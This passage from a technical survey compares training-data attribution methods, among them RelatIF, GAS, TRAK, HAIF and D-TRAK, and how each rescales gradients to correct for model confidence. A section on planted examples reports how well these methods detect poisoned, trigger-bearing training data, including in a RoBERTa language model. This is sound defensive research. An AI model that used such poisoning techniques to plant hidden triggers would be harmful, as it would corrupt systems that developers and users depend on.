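Comparing gradient directions began as a remedy for gradients that are too long. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that influence functions kept returning the same mislabelled or unusual training examples as explanations for different predictions. One of their models classified surnames by language. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", the top-ranked training examples were all Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese.

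Influence functions consider the same small change in weight for every training example. An outlier's long gradient then moves the parameters a long way, which affects many predictions at once. RelatIF instead lets every example move the parameters by the same small distance δ, and asks which example changes the test loss most. A weight change of ε moves the parameters by ε times the length of H⁻¹g_i, so the largest change allowed is δ divided by that length. Multiplying this by the influence function score, and dropping δ because it is the same for all examples, gives

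θ-RelatIF score = (g_test · H⁻¹g_i) / (length of H⁻¹g_i)

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance the parameters move:

ℓ-RelatIF score = (g_test · H⁻¹g_i) / √(g_i · H⁻¹g_i)

Here the divisor is the square root of the example's influence on itself. (Barshan and colleagues replace H here with the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the model's probabilities match the data.) Both divisors contain the factor 1−p_i, so it cancels.

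Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, using a logistic regression on handwritten digits and a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Method | Different training images chosen | Average probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Influence functions | 2,704 | 0.168 |
| Logistic regression | θ-RelatIF | 8,582 | 0.929 |
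| Small network | Influence functions | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| Small network | θ-RelatIF | 8,264 | 0.918 |

RelatIF evidently avoids ranking confidently predicted examples at the bottom, but the table is not evidence that its top-ranked examples are the right ones. A model that fits its training data well predicts most examples confidently, so any ranking unrelated to confidence would probably also have mostly confident examples at the top.

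RelatIF also measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. Removing an example always changes its weight by the same amount, whereas RelatIF compares examples using weight changes that move the parameters equally far. Other things being equal, an example at p = 0.9999 needs a weight change about 4,000 times as large as one at p = 0.6 to move the parameters the same distance. Treating the RelatIF score as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect would be what Li and colleagues call a specification mismatch.

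The division also removes information about leverage. In logistic regression, the leverage correction changes only the length of the estimated parameter shift, so θ-RelatIF gives the same score with or without it. Removing the isolated example lowers its logit by 6, while removing one of the ten identical copies lowers that copy's logit by only 0.09. θ-RelatIF does not distinguish the two cases, because each example produces a parameter change that lines up perfectly with the gradient of a test copy of itself. Normalized scores can rank every member of a decisive group near the top without measuring how much any one member matters.

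### Dropping the Hessian

RelatIF needs the product H⁻¹g_i for every training example, while ordinary influence functions need only one such product per test example. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that a single product can take hours to estimate. They also say that Barshan and colleagues tested RelatIF only on training sets of a few hundred examples. This seems to be a mistake, since the top-five lists for handwritten digits alone contained up to 30,431 different training images. But the models were small. The CIFAR-10 network had 24,234 parameters, and for the surnames Barshan and colleagues used only the last layer.

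Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix avoids the cost. Dividing by the length of the test gradient as well then gives the gradient cosine:

gradient cosine = (g_test · g_i) / (length of g_test × length of g_i)

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes gradient cosine as RelatIF without curvature. For one test image, the paper compares the ten training images ranked highest by gradient cosine with the ten ranked highest by influence functions, and describes the cosine set as more coherent. This comparison shows whether an explanation looks sensible, but not whether those images caused the prediction.

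### Renormalization and GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd turned the division into a general recipe. Renormalization replaces every gradient in an influence formula with the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Writing u_i for g_i divided by its length, and u_test for the same with the test gradient, the four standard estimators become:

| Estimator | Renormalized score | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | g_test · H⁻¹u_i | Length of the training gradient |
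| Representer points | −(1/(2λn)) × (sign of the loss derivative) × (φ_i · φ_test) | Size of the loss derivative |
| TracIn | Σ_t η_t u_i(t) · u_test(t), over the steps that used example i | Lengths of both gradients at each step |
| TracInCP, now called GAS | Σ_k η_k u_i(k) · u_test(k), over the saved checkpoints | Lengths of both gradients at each checkpoint |

Renormalized influence functions divide each training gradient by its length before applying the inverse Hessian, while θ-RelatIF divides by the length afterwards. The order matters because H⁻¹ enlarges gradients more in directions where the loss has lower curvature. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, H⁻¹ turns gradients of length 1 in those directions into vectors of length 1 and 100. Renormalization keeps this difference in length, which θ-RelatIF removes. The difference is useful when the Hessian is accurate,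 since memorized examples tend to lie in low-curvature directions, but it may be spurious when the inverse Hessian is poorly estimated.

For representer points in a model with one raw score, the sign of the loss derivative shows which of the two labels the training example supports. The method therefore becomes a comparison of features that still accounts for the labels.

GAS, short for gradient aggregated similarity, works as follows:

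1. During training, save the parameters and the learning rate at chosen moments.
2. For the prediction to be explained, take the label that the finished model predicts.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the test loss for that label and divide it by its length.
4. Compute each training example's gradient at the same checkpoint, divide it by its length, and take the dot product with the test vector.
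5. Multiply the result by the learning rate and add it to the training example's running total.
6. After the last checkpoint, rank the training examples by their totals.

Apart from the divisions, this is the same procedure as TracInCP, so it takes about the same amount of computation.

### Why dynamic methods must also rescale the test gradient

Suppose a finished model gives one training example a probability of 0.999 and another 0.5. All logit gradients have length 1. The confident example's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the test gradient, and the uncertain example's has 0.1. The model also gives the test label a probability of 0.999, so the test gradient has length 0.001.

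There is an early checkpoint as well, when the model gave all three labels a probability of 0.5. At that point the confident example had a cosine of 0.1 and the uncertain one had 0.3. With a learning rate of 1 at both checkpoints, the scores are:

| Scoring method | Confident example | Uncertain example |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint, dot product | 0.0000009 | 0.00005 |
| Final checkpoint, cosine | 0.9 | 0.1 |
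| Both checkpoints, original gradients | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Both checkpoints, only training gradients rescaled | 0.051 | 0.150 |
| Both checkpoints, all gradients rescaled (GAS) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With only the final checkpoint, rescaling the training gradients is enough to reverse the ranking. The length of the test gradient multiplies both scores equally, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. The same is true for any static method, which is why the renormalized influence function doesn't rescale the test gradient.

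With two checkpoints, the test gradient's length determines how much each checkpoint counts. The test gradient is 500 times longer at the early checkpoint, so rescaling only the training gradients leaves a score that depends almost entirely on the gradient directions at that checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that test gradients tend to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label from the final one. In both cases, the model probably does not yet rely mainly on the features behind its final prediction.

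TracIn's score estimates how much a training example lowered the test loss, and most of that drop may have happened early in training. GAS rescales the gradients, so its score no longer measures the size of the example's effect. In the isolated example without a penalty, both gradients have almost vanished by the ten late checkpoints, but their cosine is still 1 at each one, so GAS gives the example the highest possible score.

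### Rescaling each layer separately

A network's gradient is often much larger in some layers than in others. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this in ResNet9 networks trained on planted images, using test images that the planted ones caused the networks to misclassify. The first convolutional layer and the final layer contained 0.04% of the parameters but supplied more than half of the gradient's length, so on average each of their parameters contributed over 2,000 times as much as a parameter elsewhere. Dividing the whole gradient by its length preserves that imbalance, so a close match in the middle layers may hardly affect the cosine.

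Layerwise renormalization splits the gradient into one piece per layer and rescales each piece to length 1. At a single checkpoint, the score is then the sum of the per-layer cosines. This still cancels 1−p_i, because that factor multiplies every layer's piece equally.

The layerwise form weights every layer equally, regardless of its number of parameters or its relevance to the prediction. This equal weighting is a design choice, and it doesn't always help. It matters more for influence functions, because the usual approximation of the inverse Hessian can inflate the contributions of some layers. For these methods, layerwise rescaling improved the detection of planted examples by a factor of up to 3.5 over ordinary renormalization.

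### Whole gradient or loss derivative?

Dividing by the whole gradient's length removes more than the low-loss penalty. The renormalized form of representer points makes a narrower correction by dividing by the loss derivative alone. For the other estimators, Hammoudeh and Lowd divided by the whole gradient's length partly for convenience, since standard software returns the gradient for each parameter rather than the loss derivative.

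Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two options for TracInCP. On the handwritten zeros, dividing by the loss derivative alone did better than GAS, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.998. The two were about equal on speech and image data with planted triggers. GAS did better on text, which they attribute to the large size of the language model, whose output can vary greatly between examples in its sensitivity to the parameters.

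So the loss derivative seems to account for most of the problem in small networks. In larger networks, the remaining variation in gradient length can also distort the ranking.

### Finding planted examples

The broadest test of renormalization uses training sets in which someone has planted examples to control certain predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd took four published cases. In two of them, the planted examples share a trigger that also appears in the affected test examples. In the other two, they are meant to change the prediction for a single test example. The task is to rank the planted examples above the rest, given one affected prediction. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the variants of each case:

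| | Speech | Images with a trigger | Images, single target | Text, single target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted examples | 21–28 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Approximate training set size | 3,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 67,400 |
| GAS | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Layerwise GAS | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| TracInCP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| TracIn | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Influence functions | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
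| Representer points | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

GAS beats all four original estimators in every column. The gap is widest on text, where the two static methods did little better than chance. The text model was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. The number of planted texts had little effect on GAS's score, which was still 0.999 with only ten.

Renormalizing the static methods also helped in every case, usually by a factor of about ten. The largest gain, more than 600-fold, is less impressive than it sounds because the starting score was so low. Scores can't exceed 1, so a gain that large is possible only from a score below 0.002, and among these averages only representer points on text were that low.

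A method can score well on all of these tests by finding a group whose members resemble one another and the test example, even if the prediction doesn't depend on that group. In one supplementary experiment, for example, a network classified images as automobiles or dogs, and the planted images carried a trigger and the label "dog". When Hammoudeh and Lowd added the trigger to test photographs of real dogs, GAS again ranked the planted images highly, with average scores of 0.66, 0.94 and 0.99 for three kinds of trigger.

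However, the network could recognize those dogs without the planted images. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed training images in order of their scores, and the prediction didn't change until they had also removed between 28% and 51% of the ordinary images. The planted images pushed the parameters in the same direction as the test photograph did, but the prediction didn't depend on them.

### Are the directions of tiny gradients reliable?

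Dividing each gradient by its length makes a gradient of length 0.00001 count as much as one of length 10. If the short gradient is mostly noise, the division amplifies that noise.

Confidence alone doesn't make a gradient noisy, because the factor 1−p_i shrinks the whole vector evenly. The bounds from Yang and colleagues also keep the length of the logit gradient, taken with respect to the model's raw scores, between 1 and √2. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a lower bound on the gradient with respect to the parameters would need a further assumption about the network.

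Rounding can still destroy the gradient's direction. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Unless the software computes 1−p more precisely, the result is exactly zero, and the gradient becomes a zero vector, which has no direction. Adding a small constant to the divisor prevents division by zero but restores the low-loss penalty for gradients shorter than the constant.

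With more than two labels, the logit gradient also depends on how the model divides the leftover probability among the wrong labels, which is a less obvious source of noise. If two airplane photographs both have p = 0.9999, but the model gives the remaining 0.0001 to "bird" for one and to "ship" for the other, their logit gradients have a cosine of only 0.5. Half of each gradient's squared length comes from the choice between labels to which the model gives almost no probability. That choice may reflect something real about the photograph or may be arbitrary.

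Random noise rarely produces a false match, because random directions in a large model are almost at right angles to each other. An example whose gradient is pure noise therefore gets a score near zero. Noise mainly weakens true matches. If half of the squared length of an example's gradient comes from unrelated noise, its best possible cosine falls from 1 to 0.71.

Noise shared by many examples is more harmful. If thousands of gradients still contain the same irrelevant component after the useful part has gone, they will all match one another and the test gradient.

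The best evidence that final directions remain useful comes from running GAS with a single checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd did this for the images of automobiles and dogs, with the same three kinds of trigger:

| Checkpoints used | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial random parameters only | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Final parameters only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
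| Checkpoints from all of training | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At the end of training, when the gradients should be short, their directions alone identified most of the planted images. Averaging over checkpoints worked even better. It is also the main safeguard against noise, because noise that differs between checkpoints tends to cancel. In the single-target image case, however, the initial pretrained parameters identified the planted images better than the final ones did. This could be because the final gradients were noisy, or because the planted images shared different features with the target by the end of training.

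Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argue that influence estimates are unreliable for training examples with long gradients. They estimated how removing each of 100 training examples would change the parameters of a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The errors grew roughly in proportion to gradient length. This is a good reason to distrust the highest raw scores, but it doesn't show that short gradients are more reliable once all gradients are rescaled to the same length. If errors are proportional to length, rescaling would make them about the same size for short and long gradients.

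None of these experiments sorted training examples by gradient length and checked whether the rescaled scores become less accurate for examples with the shortest gradients, which would be a direct test.

### Confidence and length in language models

Work on language models often rescales gradients for a reason unrelated to confidence. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a 2024 method that scores candidate fine-tuning data by summing gradient cosines over checkpoints. According to the paper, LESS uses cosines to keep long answers from dominating through their gradient length.

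Whether this bias favors long or short answers depends on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1 and the directions are unrelated. If the loss is a sum, a 100-token answer has a gradient of length 10 and a 400-token answer has one of length 20, so long answers have an advantage. If the loss is an average, as in *Form Over Content*, the lengths are 0.1 and 0.05, so short answers have an advantage. Taking the cosine between gradients removes the bias in both cases.

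Comparing directions also removes the effect of confidence, but only if the model is equally confident about every token in the answer. In the earlier 1,000-token passage, 990 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and ten have a probability of 0.1. Suppose the tokens' logit gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the test gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of one confidently predicted token. The passage's gradient then has a cosine of just 0.00035 with the test gradient, because the ten uncertain tokens still determine the passage gradient's direction. Similarly, rescaling the news article's gradient would leave it pointing towards the gradient for the rare surname rather than the one for Paris.

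TrackStar, another method from 2024, rescales whole gradients differently. Yu and colleagues give its formula as the cosine between gradients after each is multiplied by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of average products of gradient entries. The dot product of two such vectors is g_test · R⁻¹g_i, and the length of the training vector is √(g_i · R⁻¹g_i). TrackStar is therefore close to ℓ-RelatIF, with R in place of the Fisher matrix and an extra division by the length of the test vector. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same construction with an approximate Hessian when they test LoGra, a method that compresses gradients so that influence functions take less computation.

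Rescaling whole gradients remains common. Two papers do this by replacing TracIn's dot product with the cosine between gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a text encoder to reproduce rankings by gradient cosine. It uses the cosine because it avoids an unstable inverse Hessian and doesn't overweight examples with long gradients. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses the cosine to test what kind of training text most affects the confidence that language models express in their answers.

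*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients and gradients scaled to length 1 with Adam-adjusted gradients, which LESS also uses. The Adam adjustment, which the paper calls a normalization, isn't a substitute for dividing by length, because Adam's running measures come mostly from other training examples and so don't cancel a particular example's 1−p_i. If the adjusted vector also includes Adam's running average of past gradients, a confidently predicted example adds almost nothing to it, and a cosine taken afterwards mostly compares other examples' gradients.

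### Rescaling each token

Liu and Yang correct for confidence within a passage. They were trying to identify the training text from which a model had learned a piece of personal information, but influence functions kept returning texts that contained a few tokens with very large gradients. Retraining without such tokens sometimes didn't change the parameters at all. RelatIF didn't solve the problem because it rescales each text only as a whole.

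Their method, HAIF, divides each token's gradient by its length, adds the results, and divides the sum by its own length:

HAIF score = g_test · v_i / (length of v_i), where v_i = Σ_t g_(i,t) / (length of g_(i,t))

The inner division corrects for differences in gradient length between tokens, including those caused by confidence, and the outer division corrects for the number of tokens. HAIF uses only the final parameters and no Hessian.

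Liu and Yang tested HAIF on GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 models trained on facts about invented people. They counted a trace as correct if the top-ranked training text was about the right person. When the model's answer appeared word for word in that text, HAIF raised accuracy by 20.96% to 73.71% over the best earlier influence function, depending on the model. When the model had to infer the answer, for example a date of birth from the name of a festival, the gain was 3.21% to 45.93%.

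Giving every token equal weight creates a new problem, because most tokens in a long passage are unrelated to the test question. In the 1,000-token passage, rescaling each token's gradient raises the cosine about 90-fold, from 0.00035 to 0.03, but the 999 irrelevant tokens still keep it low.

Yu and colleagues studied this dilution by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which returns a constant value. They then asked about each function in wording the documents never used, and measured what share of the N documents describing it ranked in the top N. That share stayed below 0.35 for gradient cosine and TrackStar, however many documents described each function, so rescaling whole-document gradients was not enough to fix the dilution.

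Their own correction divides each token's gradient by that token's 1−p instead of its whole length, and then averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. They tried the two changes separately on a plain dot product, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distractors that copied the wording of the questions:

| Tokens used | Original gradients | Gradients divided by 1−p |
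|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Neither change was enough alone. Selecting tokens by their original scores misses confident tokens that carry the fact, and correcting for confidence without selecting tokens leaves the fact diluted by the other tokens. Together, the two changes raised average recall across the benchmark by 72 percentage points for the dot product and 35 for TrackStar.

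The benchmark makes the right documents unusually easy to recognize because each function has a unique name. BM25, a standard keyword search method that uses no gradients, also did well on it.

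## Measuring the logit instead of the loss

Most of the corrections so far adjust the training example's gradient, but the test example can cause the same problem. If a method measures influence on the test loss, a confident prediction seems to barely change even when its logit changes a lot.

Suppose removing a group of training examples lowers a test image's logit from 8 to 4. The probability of the correct label falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, so the loss rises by only 0.018. A drop from 0 to -4 would raise the loss by 3.3, almost 190 times as much.

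| Change in logit | True rise in loss | Rise predicted by the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| 8 to 0 | 0.69 | 0.0027 |
| 0 to −4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the change in loss that an estimator would predict using the exact change in the logit but only the initial gradient of the test loss. This prediction has the loss rising at a constant rate, which is 1−p = 0.00034 at the starting logit of 8. It is 13 times too small when the logit falls to 4, and more than 250 times too small at 0.

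Estimating the change in the logit avoids this error. Anyone who needs the loss can compute it from the new logit afterwards.

Measuring the logit also has a drawback, which is that a large effect on it doesn't mean the prediction was at risk. A fall from 20 to 16 counts as much as a fall from 4 to 0, although the first has no practical consequence and the second takes the model from a confident prediction to a probability of 50%.

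### When the choice changes a ranking

For one test example and one set of parameters, measuring the logit instead of the loss doesn't change the ranking of training examples, because the factor 1−p_test is the same for all of them. If a confidently predicted training example is underestimated because its own gradient is too small, switching to the logit doesn't correct that.

This holds for the logit as defined here, log(p/(1−p)). Some papers use "logit" to mean the model's raw score for the correct label. With more than two labels, the gradient of that raw score points in a somewhat different direction, because it does not include the scores of the wrong labels. This may be why Li and colleagues found that replacing the loss with the logit changed the ranking of training examples.

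The test factor matters when a score combines predictions made with different confidence, either across checkpoints, as in TracInCP, or across several models. If the test image has a logit of 8 under one network and 2 under another, measuring the loss gives the second network about 355 times as much weight as the first, while measuring the logit weights them equally.

Comparisons between test examples have the same problem. When a training image's scores are added up over a test set, predictions the model was unsure about mostly determine the total. They also make up most of the test predictions that the image appears to have affected most. The same problem can occur within a single answer. Once a language model has produced "Addis", the next word, "Ababa", is almost certain, so the loss gradient for the whole answer mostly reflects the first word.

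### TRAK, step by step

TRAK, the method from Park and colleagues, uses the logit as its output. It approximates a neural network by a logistic regression and then applies the Newton step for removing a single example.

The starting point is an exact identity. If f = log(p/(1−p)), then

loss = log(1 + e^(−f))

for any number of labels. This is the loss of a two-label logistic regression, so a classifier with 1,000 labels becomes one binary problem. An alternative that Park and colleagues rejected as too expensive would split it into about a million.

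The first step replaces the logit with a straight-line approximation around the final parameters θ*:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (gradient of f at θ*) · (θ − θ*)

The approximate model is a logistic regression in which each example's features are its logit gradient. Park and colleagues advise linearizing much of the computation from parameters to loss, but not too much. Using the loss as the output would also linearize the last step, from logit to loss, which is strongly curved.

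These feature vectors have one entry per parameter, so the second step multiplies each by a random matrix to shorten it. The main experiments keep between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers per example. The later steps use only dot products, which random projection roughly preserves. For a model with 300 million parameters, a matrix that shortens each vector to 1,024 numbers would take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates the matrix's entries as needed instead of storing them.

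The third step applies a simplified Newton formula. Let s_i be the projected logit gradient of training example i, and s_test that of the test example. Then

TRAK score for one model = (1−p_i) × (s_test · A⁻¹ s_i), where A = Σ_j s_j s_jᵀ

The probability p_i comes from the real network rather than from its linear approximation.

In the fourth step, Park and colleagues train several networks, each on a random subset of the data, typically half. They average the factor 1−p_i over the networks, average the rest of the formula separately, and multiply the two averages. The fifth step shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to zero. It helped only on tasks with more than two labels. For ImageNet, it kept 1,000 nonzero scores per test image, so a large group of training examples with low individual scores could disappear from the results.

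### Where the confidence factor goes

Logit gradients contain no factor 1−p, so confidence doesn't shrink s_i, s_test or the matrix A. TRAK then restores the factor once for each training example, using a diagonal matrix Q, but doesn't restore it for the test example.

Logit gradients seem to stay informative late in training. On CIFAR-10, LDS was 0.100 for networks trained for one pass through the data, 0.265 for ten passes and 0.308 for 25. Logits can still saturate if the network squashes its internal values. Park and colleagues removed a squashing function just before the final layer of the language model BERT because it made the outputs saturate, and LDS improved.

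The full Newton formula uses H = Σ_j p_j(1−p_j) s_j s_jᵀ in place of A, where p_j(1−p_j) are curvature weights, and divides by the leverage term 1−h_i. The weights are tiny for confident examples, so H⁻¹ largely offsets the small factor in the numerator. TRAK loses this offset because it removes the weights but keeps the small factor.

The isolated training example from earlier has a logit of 6 and p = 0.9975. For a test copy of this example, the Newton step gives the true effect of 6, and the influence function gives 0.86. If we ignore the projection and use a single network trained on all the data, TRAK gives 0.0025. TRAK scores have no fixed scale, so this number doesn't have to match the true effect, but it includes the full low-loss penalty.

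When each network trains on a subset of the data, about half of the networks never see the isolated example, and they give its label a probability of only 0.5. The average of 1−p_i over all the networks is therefore 0.25, which raises the score about a hundredfold. The averaged factor is large for a memorized example because other data can't replace it, and it stays small for an ordinary airplane photograph. It resembles Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, which also depends on how badly models predict an example when they train without it.

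The same averaging helps much less with large groups of duplicates. If an example has one identical copy, a quarter of the networks are trained on neither, so the average of 1−p_i is still at least 0.12. With ten identical copies, only about one random half in a thousand leaves out all of them. Under the penalty used earlier, the average is then 0.0054, roughly twice the value in the full model. Park and colleagues adopted random subsets partly to handle duplicated examples, but subsets of half the data are too large to handle a group of ten.

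### Removing one term at a time

Park and colleagues tested each part of the formula on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, with 2,000 projected dimensions:

| Change to TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.499 |
| Leverage denominator added | 0.499 |
| Curvature weights added | 0.403 |
| Both added | 0.430 |
| All terms averaged together | 0.416 |
| Factor 1−p_i removed | 0.391 |
| Inverse of A removed | 0.056 |

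They describe both the leverage denominator and the curvature weights as having little effect. That is true of the denominator, but the weights lowered the LDS by almost a fifth.

A plausible reason is that the weights nearly exclude most of the data from H. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 images have p = 0.999 and the other 100 have p = 0.6. A weights all the images equally, but in H the 100 uncertain images supply about 70% of the weight if all the logit gradients are equally long. Those 100 images can span at most 100 of the 2,000 dimensions, so the inverse of H depends heavily on small, noisy values in the remaining directions.

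Using the loss as TRAK's output makes this worse, because the matrix then weights each example by (1−p)². For the isolated example, dividing by this weight raises the score from too small to about 400 on the logit scale, where the true effect is 6. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) points out that Park and colleagues got worse results with loss gradients on classification tasks, even when the LDS measured how well the scores predicted the loss. The matrix is a likely cause, because the test factor can't change the ranking within one model.

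Removing the factor 1−p_i, so that confident and uncertain training examples were treated alike, also made the predictions in this test worse, lowering the LDS to 0.391. This doesn't show that a small gradient in a single model means the example has little influence, because the factor is an average over networks that often weren't trained on the example.

The result for the leverage denominator seems to conflict with the large corrections that Rubinstein and Hopkins measured in logistic regression. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference, because the average leverage is at most about 0.2 in both cases. TRAK had 2,000 dimensions for 10,000 images, and Rubinstein and Hopkins's model of trucks and automobiles had 2,048 features for 9,600 images.

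The tests differ more than the models. LDS can miss an error that scales most scores by a similar factor or affects only a few examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins measured the size of the effect and often removed sets of similar examples, whose leverage can be well above average.

TRAK's other simplifications also mean that the denominator has little effect. If the curvature weights are dropped from the matrix but the leverage keeps its factor p(1−p), the leverage can't exceed 0.25 and is close to zero for every confident example. When the curvature weights were kept, adding the denominator raised the LDS from 0.403 to 0.430.

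The projection may matter too. In a network with millions of parameters, every image can have its own direction, but 10,000 images projected to 2,000 dimensions must share directions. Park and colleagues found that the LDS fell when they projected to too many dimensions, and they suspect that a smaller projection acts like a penalty on the model. This fits Rubinstein and Hopkins's finding that a strong penalty makes the leverage correction unnecessary. The ablation therefore supports leaving the denominator out of TRAK, but it isn't evidence that leverage is unimportant for a single memorized example.

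### Representer points without the penalty

Representer points explain a raw score instead of a loss, so they have no test factor. But the loss derivative is still large for every poorly fitted training example, and those examples can dominate the results. *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* showed this on CIFAR-10, where the method returned the same three training images for four different test images. The explanations also changed with the strength of the penalty used to refit the last layer.

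Their 2021 replacement, RPS-LJE, needs no refitting. It takes one small step away from the trained last-layer weights w, in a direction that raises the training loss, to reach nearby weights w*. The total gradient is close to zero at w, so a first-order expansion of the gradient around w* gives

w ≈ w* − H⁻¹ Σ_i g_i(w*)

Multiplying by the test features φ_test splits the raw test score into one term per training example:

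test score ≈ Σ_i [ (w* · φ_test)/n − φ_test · H⁻¹ g_i(w*) ]

The first part of each term is the same for all n training examples, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second part is an influence function for the raw score, evaluated at slightly different weights. The loss derivative is still inside g_i, but the inverse Hessian now offsets some of it.

For the isolated example, the second part is about 0.86, the same as an ordinary influence function gives, while the original representer points give the full 6. RPS-LJE still accounts for the whole logit, but nearly all of it is in the part shared equally among the training examples. The new weights therefore make explanations more specific to each test image but don't recover the effect of a memorized training example.

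Sui and colleagues tested RPS-LJE mainly by using it to find training examples that had been deliberately mislabeled. It did up to 3% better than the alternatives. They ranked each example by its contribution to the model's prediction on that same example, so the test gives little evidence about whether confidently predicted examples get the right score for other predictions.

### Other outputs for image generators

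Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the model receives an image with random noise ε added and predicts that noise. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction ε̂ and ε. Zheng and colleagues first applied TRAK with this loss as the output. The factor Q then equals 1 for every example, because the output and the training loss are the same function.

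They found by chance that gradients of other functions worked better, including some that ignore the true noise. They call the resulting method D-TRAK. These are LDS results for a model trained on CIFAR-2, with 1,000 noise levels per image:

| Function whose gradient the method uses | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Training loss with theoretical weights for each noise level | 0.13 | 0.06 |
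| Squared length of the predicted noise | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average entry of the predicted noise | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Judged by how well it predicts the training loss, the gradient of the training loss is a worse choice than the gradient of an apparently irrelevant quantity. The formulas suggest why:

gradient of the training loss = 2(ε̂ − ε) · (gradient of ε̂)

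gradient of the squared length = 2ε̂ · (gradient of ε̂)

Because the error ε̂ − ε shrinks as the model improves and ε̂ doesn't, Zheng and colleagues infer that the second form keeps more of the information in the gradient of ε̂. They also tried mixtures in which the first factor was ηε̂ − (1−η)ε. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the training loss, and rose when η moved in either direction, as one would expect if the cancellation between ε̂ and ε were the problem.

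The timing fits as well. D-TRAK did best with the final checkpoint, but TRAK with the training loss did better with an earlier one.

But short gradients can't be the whole explanation. With 100 noise levels and a larger projection, D-TRAK reached an LDS of 0.34 on the held-out images, while RelatIF and renormalized influence functions scored 0.23 and 0.21, about the same as TRAK. In a diffusion model, the error is a vector with one entry for every value in the image, so it changes the gradient's direction as well as its length, and dividing by the length doesn't undo the change in direction.

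D-TRAK also outperformed TRAK in a retraining test. Zheng and colleagues removed each method's 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained the model, and generated images from the same random noise as before. On CIFAR-2, the median similarity to the original generated images was 0.943 after removing TRAK's choices and 0.881 after removing D-TRAK's. The lower similarity means that the images D-TRAK chose had more influence on what the model generated.

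*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) describes D-TRAK as TRAK with its residual term replaced by an identity matrix. In classification, dropping the equivalent term lowered the LDS, so the task may determine whether the formula should include the training example's error. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced D-TRAK, say they have no satisfactory theory of why it works.

### Saturation in fact tracing

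Fact tracing is the search for the training text from which a language model learned a particular fact. Two papers on fact tracing discuss saturation, but neither measures how a fact's gradient shrinks as the model learns that fact.

If a model already knew a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on a question about that fact stays close to zero throughout fine-tuning, so TracIn has almost nothing to add up. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by keeping only questions that the model mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They also built a second dataset from invented facts about numbered entities, which no model could have seen.

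Akyürek and colleagues used only loss gradients and graded rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct text. On real facts, TracIn with rescaled gradients scored 0.49 and keyword search with BM25 scored 0.78. On invented facts, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. They see this as a sign that saturation matters. But the invented facts also shared less wording with the questions and had no near-equivalents in the pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation.

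*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, compared output functions by using an eight-billion-parameter model to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.295 with the loss, 0.293 with the logit and 0.288 with the raw score of the correct token.

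This near-tie isn't evidence that confidence is harmless, because Chang and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by its 1−p again after switching to the logit or raw score. For the logit, the chain rule makes that product equal to the loss gradient, so the two versions should perform almost identically.

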